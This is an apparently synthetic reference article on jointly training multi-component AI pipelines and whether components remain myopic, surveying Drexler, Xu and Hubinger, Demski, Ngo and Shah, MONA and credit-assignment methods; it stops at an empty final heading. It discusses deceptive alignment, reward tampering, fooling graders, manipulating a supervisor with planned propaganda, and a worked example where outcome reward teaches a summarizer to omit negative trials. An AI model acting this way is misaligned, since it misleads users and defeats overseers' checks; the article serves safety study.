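# Joint training of multi-component AI systems and whether their components stay myopic

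## Composite AI systems, horizons and joint training

A composite AI system consists of several components that pass their outputs to one another. Each component has its own task and may be a separate model, a role that a prompt gives to a shared model, or a subpolicy (a learned routine that a larger controller can call). Joint training, or end-to-end training, updates several components to increase a single reward for the system's final result. It matters for AI safety because some proposals for keeping AI systems correctable rely on myopic components, whose behaviour doesn't account for anything after their own step. When the reward is for the final result, the training of earlier steps also depends on what happens in later ones.

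Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) observed in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that the best results in AI came increasingly from systems with several components. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) survey ways to tune such systems in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*. They also use the term "compound AI systems", applying it to what other researchers call multi-agent systems, language-model pipelines or language-model programs.

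### One question, four components

A system that answers factual questions with the help of a search engine can be built from four components, each of which does one short job. Suppose a user asks which country the architect of the Sydney Opera House came from. A planner splits the question in two (find the architect, then find that person's country). A searcher writes a query for each part and collects passages. A summarizer reduces the passages to a line or two, such as "Jørn Utzon was a Dane from Copenhagen". An answerer reads those lines and writes "Denmark", which is the only output the user sees.

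Real systems follow this pattern with variations. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a team with a Leader that breaks a question into subtasks, Searchers that retrieve and summarize, and an Answerer that works from the reports the Leader selects. One language model of about four billion parameters plays every role, with a different prompt for each, so an update for one role also changes the others. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) divides similar work among a Master, a Planner, an Executor and a Writer.

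### The vocabulary of training

Engineers train many such components with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries outputs, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. A component's policy is its rule for turning an input into an output. In a language model, the policy gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Here, a step is one component's turn, such as writing the plan, though technical papers often count each search call or token as a step. An episode is a complete run from the question to the final answer.

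A reward is a number that rates a step or an episode. A local score rates how well a component did its own step, regardless of the final result. For example, a grader might check whether the summarizer's lines agree with the passages. An outcome reward rates the whole system's final result, for instance 1 for "Denmark" and 0 for anything else.

The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Later rewards usually shrink by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

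$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Suppose the only reward in the example is a 1 for the correct answer at the fourth step. The planner acted three steps earlier, so its return is $\gamma^3$, which is 1 without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), about 0.73 for $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.125 for $\gamma = 0.5$, and 0 for $\gamma = 0$. The horizon is how far into the future rewards count toward an action's return. It includes only the current step when $\gamma = 0$ and the whole episode when $\gamma = 1$.

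The discount factor alone does not determine the horizon, though. A programmer can define the planner's turn as a complete one-step episode, treat the rest of the pipeline as part of the grader, and immediately reward the planner according to whether the final answer is correct. The discount factor then has no delayed reward to reduce, so training fully counts an event three steps away even though the episode is formally one step long. The Leader in Sun and colleagues' system learns in a similar way. Its reward is nine-tenths team success and one-tenth a bonus for search activity, and it applies to everything the Leader writes in a run, with no discount for distance from the answer.

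Rewards change weights through a gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the score would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves all the weights a little in the direction of the gradient, then repeats. Inside a single neural network, backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, and multiplying the effects along the way. Every operation between the weights and the output must be differentiable, which roughly means that a tiny change in its input produces a proportionate tiny change in its output.

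Gradients cannot pass directly through text. The planner outputs discrete words, and no tiny adjustment turns "architect" into "builder". The search engine in the middle, which returns documents, is not differentiable either. Lee and colleagues give this as the reason composite systems need their own methods. Policy-gradient methods are one way around the problem. They run the system many times, compare the scores, and raise the probability of the outputs that occurred in the better runs. This requires differentiating only the component's own output probabilities, not anything that happens afterwards, so the final score can change the planner's weights despite the search engine between them.

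### Why short horizons looked safer

Correcting an AI system means stopping, editing, retraining or replacing it. A component that is corrected can lose only the rewards it would have collected later. If training counted only the current step, the component has no later rewards to protect. Resisting correction would gain it nothing and would divert effort from earning the current reward.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea into a general proposal called Comprehensive AI Services. It described a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task, that together would cover everything a single superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI had pictured such an agent, with goals of its own.

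Drexler's safety argument begins with instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom's thesis that a wide range of final goals would lead an agent to the same subgoals, including preserving itself, protecting its current goals and acquiring resources. Drexler pointed out that the thesis applies only to final goals that concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the current sentence, however much intelligence goes into the translation. He argued that for tasks of bounded scope and duration, longer-term subgoals offer no net benefit and waste resources, so optimization pressure can be used to select against them.

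A narrow subject does not by itself keep a system from pursuing remote and long-term effects. Drexler recalled AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. Drexler's argument therefore depends on limits in time and space and on a penalty for resource use and side effects. Under those conditions, remote and long-term effects add nothing to the objective, so nothing optimizes for them.

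Drexler was less worried about training services together than this argument would suggest. He granted that end-to-end training tends to produce black boxes, in which engineers might be unable to identify the separate functions and test them one by one. But he expected the variety of real tasks to limit how widely it would be used. A system that both converses and drives has many purposes, and he thought it would do better to draw on skills learned in depth for many uses than on skills learned inside one application. He proposed some joint training himself, to align the representations that components use to find others that provide the services they need. He also assured readers that a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, but not tasks that both use a lot of resources and are irrelevant to external objectives.

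That assurance rules out waste, but a planner could still word its plan to steer a later component towards answers that score well. When the external objective is the final result, such steering is relevant to that objective and may use almost no extra resources. Drexler described a version of this problem for human clients. If developers optimize advice for its results, they also optimize it to make the client follow it, which rewards manipulation. He proposed judging advice by the results it would have if the client accepted it. The same reasoning applies when the client is another component. Drexler also warned that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he listed the use of end-to-end learning in structured systems as a topic for further inquiry.

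*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, called the proposal's ideas important but many of its conclusions unconvincing. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his conceptual model fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. One such divergence weakens the safety case. Drexler's 2019 argument assumed that specialization would remove surplus abilities, so an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a planner is not specialized in this way, and may well be able to do a great deal besides planning. The safety argument for such components therefore has to rest on what their training rewards rather than on what they are unable to do.

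### Why builders train on the final result

Users want a correct answer, and few of them care how elegant the plan was. Lee and colleagues' formal statement of the optimization problem reflects this:

$$\max_{\Phi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu(\Phi(q_i), m_i)$$

The symbol $\Phi$ stands for the whole system, $q_i$ for a training question, $m_i$ for information such as the reference answer, and $\mu$ for the measure that scores the system's response. No term refers to the plan, the queries or the summary, so a plan that looks clumsy but leads to correct answers counts for more than one that looks good but does not.

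Local scores could in principle fill the gap, but someone has to define a good plan or a good search report. Builders often leave that to another language model, which has its own biases and makes reasoning errors. Sun and colleagues trained a Leader–Searcher–Answerer team on a combination of team success and a prompted judge's scores for the Searchers' reports. They trained a simpler workflow, with one Searcher and one Answerer, mainly on answer correctness. Across seven question-answering datasets, the team averaged 28.60 percent correct before training and the simpler workflow 25.09. After training, the team averaged 34.62 percent and the simpler workflow 36.07. The two systems also differ in structure, so the judge's scores may not explain the whole change, and the share of questions that each solved at least once in four attempts was practically the same. Still, the result is consistent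 with the complaint that a judge's scores for intermediate work are a weak guide to what improves the final answer.

Sun and colleagues' own method, which trains different components on different signals, reached 38.68 percent. The Leader and the Answerer learn mostly from whether answers are correct. The Searchers learn from a Teacher, a frozen model (one not updated during this training) that rates their wording token by token. The Teacher had earlier been trained on answer correctness, so even its token-level ratings were shaped by final results.

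A Searcher's task depends on how the Leader currently divides questions, and a change in one component can leave another with behavior that no longer fits. Builders can manage this by training the components in turn. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) trains the planner first and then freezes it, so that the answerer learns from a stable supply of plans, with scores for intermediate branches as well as the final report. *AI-SearchPlanner* (2025) trains only a small planner and leaves a large answer generator frozen. This is not strictly joint training, since only one component changes, but the planner's reward still includes the gain in answer quality from its planning, and that gain depends on what the generator does later.

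Lee and colleagues classify 26 methods by whether the system's layout is fixed or can change, and by whether the learning signal is numerical or written feedback. TextGrad, for example, has a language model criticize the final output and then passes suggestions back to each component's prompt. SiriuS fine-tunes each role on its own part in successful runs, while GPTSwarm uses a policy gradient to adjust which components send messages to which. Only ten of the 26 methods require changing a model's weights, and in five of those the model being changed is one that writes the pipeline. Lee and colleagues trace both kinds of signal to the measured performance of the whole system.

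Research on joint training with reinforcement learning is young. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) found that nearly all the selected papers on training teams of language models fell within an 18-month window. Zhang's clearest public example of trained coordination in an industrial system was the agent swarm of Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot. For OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the public documents Zhang examined up to May 2026 describe agents working in parallel but not whether they are trained to coordinate. It is therefore hard to tell from outside how many commercial systems already train their components on a shared result.

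Drexler inferred how far a component's incentives reach from the bounds of its task. In a jointly trained system, however, a component's reward can depend on what happens after its task ends. The planner finishes its work when it has written the plan, but the score that changes its weights arrives only after the searcher, the summarizer and the answerer have all acted. Researchers use "myopic" in more than one sense, but in every sense it is unclear whether components with short tasks are still myopic when training judges them all by the final result.

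## What it means for a component to be myopic

The word "myopic" can describe a component's task, its training, its behaviour or its reasoning. A component has a short task if its job ends with its own step. It has myopic training if only the reward for its present step changes its weights. It behaves myopically, and is a myopic component, if it does not alter its output for the sake of later steps. It has myopic cognition if the computation behind its output does not take later steps into account.

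None of these properties guarantees the next. For example, a planner that learns from the correctness of the final answer has a short task, but its training is not myopic.

Myopic training can leave far-sighted behaviour in place. Suppose builders start with a general-purpose language model that already words its plans so that other programs can use them easily, and then train it on a local score for plan quality. If the grader gives helpful and unhelpful wordings the same score, this training doesn't discourage the habit. The planner keeps helping the searcher, even though it was never rewarded for the search.

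A component can also behave myopically while thinking ahead. A summarizer might predict how the answerer will use its summary, yet write the same summary it would have written without that prediction. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) describes a more worrying version, in which an inner optimizer (a trained model that searches for ways to achieve some objective) could give myopic responses throughout training while having less myopic values.

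Myopic cognition does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Joint training could give a planner the fixed habit of ending every plan with "answer in one word", because plans with that ending led to better scores. Training would then have selected the phrase for its effect on the answerer, but the planner need not predict anything about the answerer when it writes the phrase.

Drexler's safety argument starts from the premise that components are given short tasks. To show that a component has no reason to resist correction, Drexler must establish that it at least behaves myopically, so each step from one of these properties to the next needs a separate argument.

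### A discount rate of zero

In *Open Problems in Myopia* (2021), Xu and Hubinger call an agent time-limited myopic if its time discount rate is zero, by which they mean $\gamma = 0$. (In economics, a discount rate of zero means the opposite, that the future counts fully.) The definition concerns what the agent is trying to maximize, which Xu and Hubinger distinguish from the reward it receives in training. They say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that nobody yet knows precisely what myopic cognition is.

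They hoped that such myopia would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because it expects to pursue other goals later. This deception gives up reward now for reward later. In their test case, an agent that presses a button gains 1 reward in this episode and loses 10 in the next. Not pressing resembles deception, so the designer wants an agent that reliably presses the button. An agent with a discount rate of zero apparently should do so.

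An agent that cares only about its current step may still refrain from taking a gain of 1 that would make its successor lose 10. The agent at step $T$ may reason that its predecessor at step $T-1$ thinks as it does and has therefore made the same choice. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too and spared it the loss of 10. Giving up 1 then seems to come with a benefit of 10, so the agent refrains without caring about the future. This is superrationality, the expectation that similar reasoners will choose alike. Composite systems come close to meeting this condition when one model plays every role, as in Sun and colleagues' system, because the planner and the answerer then probably share much of their reasoning.

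An agent's uncertainty about its own position has a similar effect. Suppose a press gives the agent 1 but takes 10 from every agent acting after step 1,000. An agent that does not know its step expects $1 - 10p$ from pressing, where $p$ is the probability it gives to being past step 1,000, so it refrains once $p$ exceeds 10 percent. A system that cannot tell training from deployment may be in a similar situation.

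In one of Xu and Hubinger's cases, an agent can press one of two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the agent a reward of 1. The second gives the agent a reward of -1 and its predecessor a reward of 10. The agent might press the second button because it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should ever exist. Decision theorists call this a counterfactual mugging.

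Knowing that an agent is myopic also cannot establish that it is safe, because every possible sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. An agent can pursue any goal myopically, including "do not press the button". Xu and Hubinger doubt that this matters much in practice, because a goal such as "do well at training" is more complicated than most goals that training would reward, and they see no series of small improvements leading to it.

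They propose a deliberately "dumb" decision theory as a remedy for the other problems. Its agents would defect against their own copies, never doubt who they are and never turn themselves into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, meets several of these conditions but fails the last, because its agents would often do better by rewriting themselves. These conclusions apply to idealized agents that maximize reward exactly, and it is an open question whether a small search component reasons about its predecessors at all.

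### Influence that training ignores

Demski asked why myopia arises so readily. He called an agent partial if it optimizes through only some of the channels by which it affects the world. Prediction is the standard example. When a forecaster's beliefs disagree with the facts, we want the forecaster to change its beliefs rather than the facts.

Ordinary supervised learning seems to encourage this restraint. Suppose a network could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. On the next question, the gradient strengthens the parts of the network that answer it well, but gives no special credit to the parts that made it easy, which already increased the loss on the earlier question. Demski compares the parts that benefit to parasites, and expects them to crowd out the manipulation in the long run. Reinforcement learning differs because it explicitly credits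 earlier actions with later rewards. In a pipeline, a planner trained only on a local score is likewise penalized for sacrificing that score to help later components, whereas joint training credits it for the help.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the comments that the cause is an assumption of independence. Learning algorithms treat each example as a separate draw, so they cannot represent how one answer affects the next question. Demski came to think that independence was only a clear illustration, because some sequence predictors that don't assume it also have no incentive to manipulate.

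The argument has limits, some of which Demski stated himself. Once an inner optimizer exists, credit no longer spreads among competing parts, because one coherent structure both sets up the benefit and receives it. Hubinger added that a far-sighted system could behave myopically to deceive, and that training may find far-sighted algorithms more easily than myopic ones. Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that a model that cares only about its present score might still tamper with that score. For example, a perfectly myopic summarizer could write lines that fool its grader. Demski agreed with Wei Dai and allowed that myopia may be a weaker condition than the one-way optimization he had in mind.

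### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, argued that builders should not rely on myopic training. His first reason was that an agent trained only on immediate rewards cannot learn from later ones whether its action was good. The supervisor must therefore include an estimate of the action's long-term effects in the immediate reward, which is much harder than recognizing a good result afterwards. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could learn from a simple rule for who had won. To train it myopically, its developers would have had to understand the merits of each move before the program did, which Ngo thought would have delayed the project by years or decades.

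He then argued that this estimate brings back the incentives that myopia was supposed to remove. Let $M(s,a)$ be the supervisor's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$, given before anyone knows the results. An ordinary reward function always exists for which $M$ is exactly the long-term value of each action, provided that the agent acts optimally afterwards:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

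Here $s'$ is the next situation. Suppose that $\gamma = 1$, and that the supervisor gives a plan an approval rating of 0.8 and the best search that could follow it a rating of 0.9, after which the episode ends. The equivalent rewards are −0.1 for the plan and 0.9 for the search, which add up to 0.8. An agent that learns myopically from $M$ has the same best policy as an agent that learns far-sightedly from $R$. If long-term planning helps one of them choose well, it also helps the other.

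Ngo granted that the equivalence fails when an agent can interfere with its own training. If an agent could inflate the reward at certain steps, far-sighted training would teach it to seek out those steps, while myopic training would teach it only to exploit them when they came up. But he thought basic precautions would make it very unlikely for an agent to discover such tampering by accident. An agent that tampered would do so because it already wanted to, and the problem would be how it came to want that.

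Ngo conceded that the argument for myopia is stronger for manipulation of the supervisor, which is easier to discover by accident. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor has to predict the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph, and the predicted propaganda may sway the supervisor as the real book would. Ngo argued that if the prediction is too rough to have this effect, it is probably also too rough to reward other plans that depend on detail, such as choosing the nuts and bolts for a rocket months before assembly.

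Hubinger objected that this argument does not apply to imitation, because training then scores only how closely the agent's output matches what the overseer would have produced, and nobody evaluates the consequences of the output. Ngo called the point reasonable but did not expect pure imitation to compete with other methods. He favoured adding some myopic supervision to training that was mostly far-sighted.

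Shah agreed that perfect approval and perfect reward are interchangeable, and that myopic training probably does not produce myopic cognition, least of all in generally intelligent systems. He still defended approval, arguing that a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, because most simple rewards favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A small mistake in approval is unlikely to have that effect, he argued, since a supervisor would have to approve of the individual steps. He cited a well-known boat-racing program that learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race, and said that no human judge would have approved of the circling.

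Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the supervisor approves whatever will lead to more berries, approval will encourage the same power-seeking as a reward for berries would. Shah answered that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove. He also suggested that the supervisor could watch a whole episode before approving each action, so that myopic training would lose less information. Ngo objected that if the early actions manipulate the supervisor into admiring the end of the episode, the supervisor will approve of all of them.

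Ngo and Shah eventually broadly agreed that the crux was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, at least when the overseer is more capable than the agent. His view is plausible for a question-answering pipeline, where a judge can see, without predicting the final answer, that a plan leaves out half the question. Ngo's worry is stronger when a plan's merit depends on details that only later components will work out. Ngo's equivalence holds in either case, so myopic training alone does not show that a component is myopic.

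### Hard cases

A language model is first trained to predict the next token of existing text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, which GPT-4 mostly wrote from a person's ideas, separates three questions about whether such a model is myopic. The model may well think about the future, because predicting the next move in the record of a chess game can require working out the replies. Training also adapts the model's earlier internal computations to later predictions. Researchers have defined this effect mathematically for transformers, the networks behind most language models. But training gives the model no reason to choose a token in order to make the rest of the text easier to predict, because the text already exists and predictions can't change it. This property is called consequence-blindness, and it is less certain when the training text comes from models.

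A comment under the post restates the distinction in terms of components. A shared reader $f$ turns an input $x$ into an internal representation. $g_1$ uses the representation to predict a first answer, and $g_2$ uses both the representation and that answer to predict a second. Suppose $x$ is 10, the first answer is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second is the eleventh, 89. If $g_2$ were too small to calculate 89 alone, $g_1$ could help by outputting 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that $g_2$ would only have to add 55 and 34. But $g_1$ does not learn to do this, because it is trained only on the accuracy of its own answer, and the decimals make that answer slightly wrong. The shared reader, however, is trained on both predictions, so if its capacity is limited, it may give up some accuracy on the first answer to improve the second.

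Some machine-learning researchers instead use "myopic" to mean bad at planning. Raghunathan, in *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction* (2026), calls standard token-by-token generation "fundamentally myopic" because next-token learning fails on small tasks that require planning. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), note that researchers largely attribute such weaknesses to teacher forcing, in which the model always continues real text during training, never its own output. A component that plans badly may still favour later steps whenever it can, so poor planning gives little assurance of safety.

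An imitator of a far-sighted human is harder to classify. Its training can be entirely myopic, scoring each step on how well it matches what the person would do. If the person writes plans that suit a particular searcher, a good imitator will write them too. Xu and Hubinger point out that a time-limited myopic imitator would not imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier. For example, it would not give someone an oversimplified plan so that the person's next actions were easier to copy. The foresight in its output comes from the person, which helps only to the extent that the person is safe to copy. A model that faithfully predicts people who seek power will produce power-seeking actions.

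A judge who thinks ahead can also bring foresight into a component. The planner receives its reward immediately, but the judge bases that reward on how useful the plan is likely to be. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this combination of short-sighted optimization and far-sighted approval. Daniel Filan explained the hope behind it when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the method's developers, on the podcast AXRP (2025). Tampering with a reward benefits the agent only at later steps, so if the judge sees no particular merit in the tampering when it happens, training never reinforces it. The planner will still act to help later components, but only in ways that the judge recognizes and likes.

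The last case needs no training. A builder can write in the planner's prompt that the system's purpose is to give the user a correct answer, and that a searcher that handles names poorly will carry out the plan. A capable language model will probably then spell the names out. It changes its output to help a later step, even though its task is short and it was never trained on an outcome reward. It might stop doing this if the prompt were different.

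### A criterion based on equal local scores

Tasks and rewards do not settle these cases, so a usable criterion has to look at the component's choices. The criterion used here is whether, among outputs with equal local scores, the component favours those that help later steps, and whether it would stop favouring those outputs if the later steps changed. This is the reference's own synthesis, not an established definition.

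Suppose the grader gives two summaries the same score for accuracy: "Jørn Utzon was a Dane from Copenhagen" and "Jørn Utzon came from Denmark". The current answerer makes fewer mistakes with the second because it can copy the country's name. A summarizer that optimized only its own step would have no reason to prefer the second for the answerer's benefit. If it does prefer such wordings across many pairs, it may be adapting to the answerer, or it may just favor short, plain sentences. To separate these explanations, a tester replaces the answerer with one that does better with "Dane". A preference for plain sentences would persist, and so would a fixed habit from earlier joint training, at least until training continued with the new answerer. A summarizer that was adapting to the answerer and had information about the change would switch. The tester therefore has to record what the summarizer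 can observe about the later steps and whether it receives further training, because both can affect whether its preference changes.

*Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* used a similar comparison in an earlier test. The model chooses between offensive and inoffensive phrases, each behind a neutral label such as "A" or "heads". Without the labels, even a myopic model might avoid a phrase because it begins with a rare swear word. Some prompts imply that the model will have to repeat the chosen phrase later, while others leave this open. Only a clearly stronger preference when the prompt implies repetition counts as evidence that the model gives up accuracy on the next token to improve it on later ones.

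A far-sighted judge's approval is the local score, because the judge gives it before the results are known. The tester therefore compares outputs that the judge rates equally. If the component still prefers outputs that help later components, that preference must come from something other than the judge's reward. The imitator may well favour such outputs too, and it will change them when the person it copies would. The prompted planner should change its outputs as soon as its prompt describes a different searcher.

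Comparing outputs with equal local scores is a sensitive test, because the component can help later steps without lowering its own score. A component that accepts a lower local score to help later steps shows a stronger tendency of the same kind. However, the criterion is only as reliable as the grader, since two summaries with the same score may still differ in quality. It also cannot identify a component that considers later steps but does not yet act on them.

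## Credit assignment: how a final score changes an early component

Joint training can teach a summarizer to favour wordings that suit the answerer, but only if something links those wordings to the better answers. Credit assignment means deciding how much of a result to attribute to each earlier action or component. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods for language models, treats it as the shared bottleneck in training these models with reinforcement learning. The problem gets harder as training moves from a single chain of reasoning to agents that use tools, and then to teams of agents. The survey counts 21 core methods for reasoning, 31 for agents or mixed settings, and only 4 for teams.

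All these methods use the chain rule when a component passes numbers to the next one, and the policy gradient when it passes text.

### Links that carry numbers

A network that encodes documents can hand its vectors straight to a network that reads them. In the simplest version, the first component turns its input $x$ into a number $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ is one of its weights, and the second turns $y$ into $z = g(y)$. The first component receives a local score $r(y)$ and the whole system receives an outcome reward $R(z)$. Training maximizes $J = r(y) + \gamma R(z)$, so $\gamma$ sets how much the outcome counts beside the local score. The chain rule gives

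$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \left[\, r'(y) + \gamma\, R'(z)\, g'(y) \,\right] \frac{dy}{d\theta}$$

The factor $g'(y)$ measures how strongly the second component responds to a small change in its input. Suppose that $y = 2\theta$, $z = 3y$ and $R = -(z-12)^2$, with no local score and $\gamma = 1$. At $\theta = 1$ the system outputs 6, which is below the optimum of 12. The derivatives of $R$ with respect to $z$, $z$ with respect to $y$, and $y$ with respect to $\theta$ are 12, 3 and 2. Their product is 72, so training raises $\theta$. If the second component multiplied by −3 instead, the product would be −216 and training would lower $\theta$. The direction in which training moves $\theta$ here depends on the second component's multiplier, even if the second component is frozen.

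### Links that carry text

A summary is text, so $g'(y)$ does not exist. The way around this is to adjust how often the summarizer writes each summary. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that it writes summary $y$ for a given set of passages, and let $Q(y) = r(y) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid y]$ be the local score plus the weighted average outcome once $y$ has gone to the answerer. The expected total is

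$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, Q(y)$$

Changing $\theta$ changes how often each summary occurs, but not what happens after a given summary. Only $\pi_\theta$ therefore has a gradient. Since $\nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y)\, Q(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\, Q(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\bigl(r(y) + \gamma R\bigr)\right]$$

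The last expression is an average over summaries that the component writes, so engineers can estimate it by running the system. For each run, they compute the direction that would make the summary more likely and multiply it by the sum of the local score and $\gamma$ times the outcome reward. They then average the results.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) sets out the conditions for both derivations. The policy gradient requires the summarizer's probabilities to vary smoothly with its weights. The engineers do not need to know the later components' probabilities, so one of those components can be a commercial model that they can query but not inspect.

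Their main theorem covers systems that mix the two kinds of link. The full gradient multiplies each random output's log-probability gradient by the sum of all the costs that output influences, then adds chain-rule terms for the differentiable paths. The sum has no cut-off, so it includes a reward ten components later if the output can affect that reward. Myopic training deliberately drops the later terms, so it no longer follows the gradient of the system's result.

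The derivation above also requires that $\theta$ belong to the summarizer alone. When one model plays every role, as in Sun and colleagues' team, the gradient has another term for the answerer's words. That term can change how the model summarizes even if the summaries did not affect the result.

### A summarizer with two options

Rewarding the final outcome can reverse what a component would learn from its local score, as in this invented example. A user asks whether a treatment works. Three trials found a benefit and two found none. A faithful summary reports all five, and a grader gives it a local score of 1.0. A slanted summary leaves out the two negative trials and gets 0.9. The reference answer is "yes", but the answerer tends to hedge when it reads about mixed evidence, so its average outcome reward is 0.5 after the faithful summary and 0.8 after the slanted one.

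Let the summarizer choose the slanted version with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The parameter $\theta$ is called a logit, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to it is $p(1-p)$. The gradient of the expected total is then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\left[(0.9 + 0.8\gamma) - (1.0 + 0.5\gamma)\right] = p(1-p)\,(-0.1 + 0.3\gamma)$$

If the summarizer starts out equally likely to produce either version, $p = 0.5$ and $p(1-p) = 0.25$. On the local score alone, the gradient is $0.25 \times (-0.1) = -0.025$, so training moves the summarizer towards the faithful version. As more of the outcome is added, the gradient changes sign at $\gamma = 1/3$, and at $\gamma = 1$, where the outcome counts in full, it is $0.25 \times 0.2 = +0.05$, which moves the summarizer towards the slanted version.

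The sign does not depend on $p$, so training keeps pushing the same way until the summarizer makes one choice almost every time, even if that choice has only a modest advantage in average reward. If the grader missed the omission and gave both summaries 1.0, the bracket would shrink to $0.3\gamma$, which is positive for any positive $\gamma$. Training therefore favours preparation (changing an output to help later components) when the change does not lower the local score, as long as the final outcome has any weight.

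These gradients are averages, and the gradients from single runs vary widely around them. Suppose each answer earns either 1 or 0, so that 0.5 and 0.8 are success rates. Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, here the average total of 1.6. Schulman and colleagues show that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce its variance, provided the baseline does not depend on the output. Even with this baseline, 35 percent of runs in the example push the summarizer towards the faithful version, because a slanted summary happened to lead to a wrong answer or a faithful one to a right answer. The standard deviation of a single run's gradient is about 0.23, more than four times the average of 0.05. Real summaries contain many tokens, which makes the noise worse.

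### Shared rewards, forecasts and reruns

The crudest method gives every component the same team reward. The summarizer then learns only whether runs that contained its output tended to end well. A good search can make up for a bad summary, and both get the credit. According to Zhang, a component that contributes almost nothing also gets as much credit as the rest, and a single message that turns a 1,500-step run from failure to success gets no more credit than a routine message.

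Zhang's survey sorts the alternatives by where they attach a reward or other training signal. Its eight levels are the whole team, the decisions of an orchestrator (the component that assigns work), a role, an agent, a turn, a message, a tool call and a token. Of the 84 works in its collection, 23 attach the signal to agents and only 2 to messages. One of those two estimates what would have happened if a component had sent a different message.

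A learned value function, or critic, predicts a run's final reward before the run finishes. Trainers fit it to past runs and use its predictions to score new outputs. In the example, an accurate critic would assign 0.5 to the faithful summary and 0.8 to the slanted one as soon as each was written, so the scores would not depend on chance variation in a single answer. To do so, it has to capture how the answerer responds to mixed evidence. The summarizer's updates then depend on information about the answerer that a grader of faithfulness would never use. The critic can also be wrong about the answerer, in which case the summarizer will learn to write summaries that suit the critic's predictions rather than the answerer's actual behavior.

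Counterfactual methods try the alternatives instead of predicting their results. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, C3, for teams of components that communicate through text. C3 records a run up to one component's turn, samples several possible messages from that component, and has the rest of the team finish the run from each. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other messages. C3 holds fixed only what came before the turn, because it measures how the message changes what follows. In the example, comparing the two summaries over enough reruns would give the slanted one a credit of +0.3 and the faithful one −0.3.

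To compare C3 with a critic, Chen and colleagues used two agents, a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that then writes the solution. They built a reference ranking by continuing each alternative message 16 times. Two rankings built this way had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. C3 reached 0.69 with four continuations per message. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29, so it was much worse at identifying which messages would help. Averaged over five training runs, a two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on a set of mathematics problems than a team trained with the stronger of two established methods.

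Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a simpler counterfactual in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, comparing the team's result with what it would have been without a given agent. This is a version of difference rewards, an older method that credits an agent with the difference its action makes to the team. They found that assigning credit explicitly often improved a two-agent team's mathematical reasoning, although the gains varied across models and datasets.

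Removal measures the value of having the component at all rather than the value of one message over another. If the answerer would be right 40 percent of the time without any summary, removal credits the faithful summary with 0.1 and the slanted one with 0.4. Chen and colleagues prove that removal shifts the credit of every message at a given turn by the same amount. It can therefore distort comparisons between components, but it does not change the order of the summarizer's options, and the slanted summary still leads by 0.3 on the outcome.

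Reruns take a lot of compute. If C3 is limited to eight reruns per question over five turns, it has fewer than two alternatives per turn and so nothing to compare. Its guarantee also fails if something outside the recorded text affects the rest of the run, such as a website that has changed in the meantime. Zhang doubts that counterfactual credit is practical for runs of about a thousand steps unless a learned estimator replaces the reruns, and found no published example of one.

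### Bids between components

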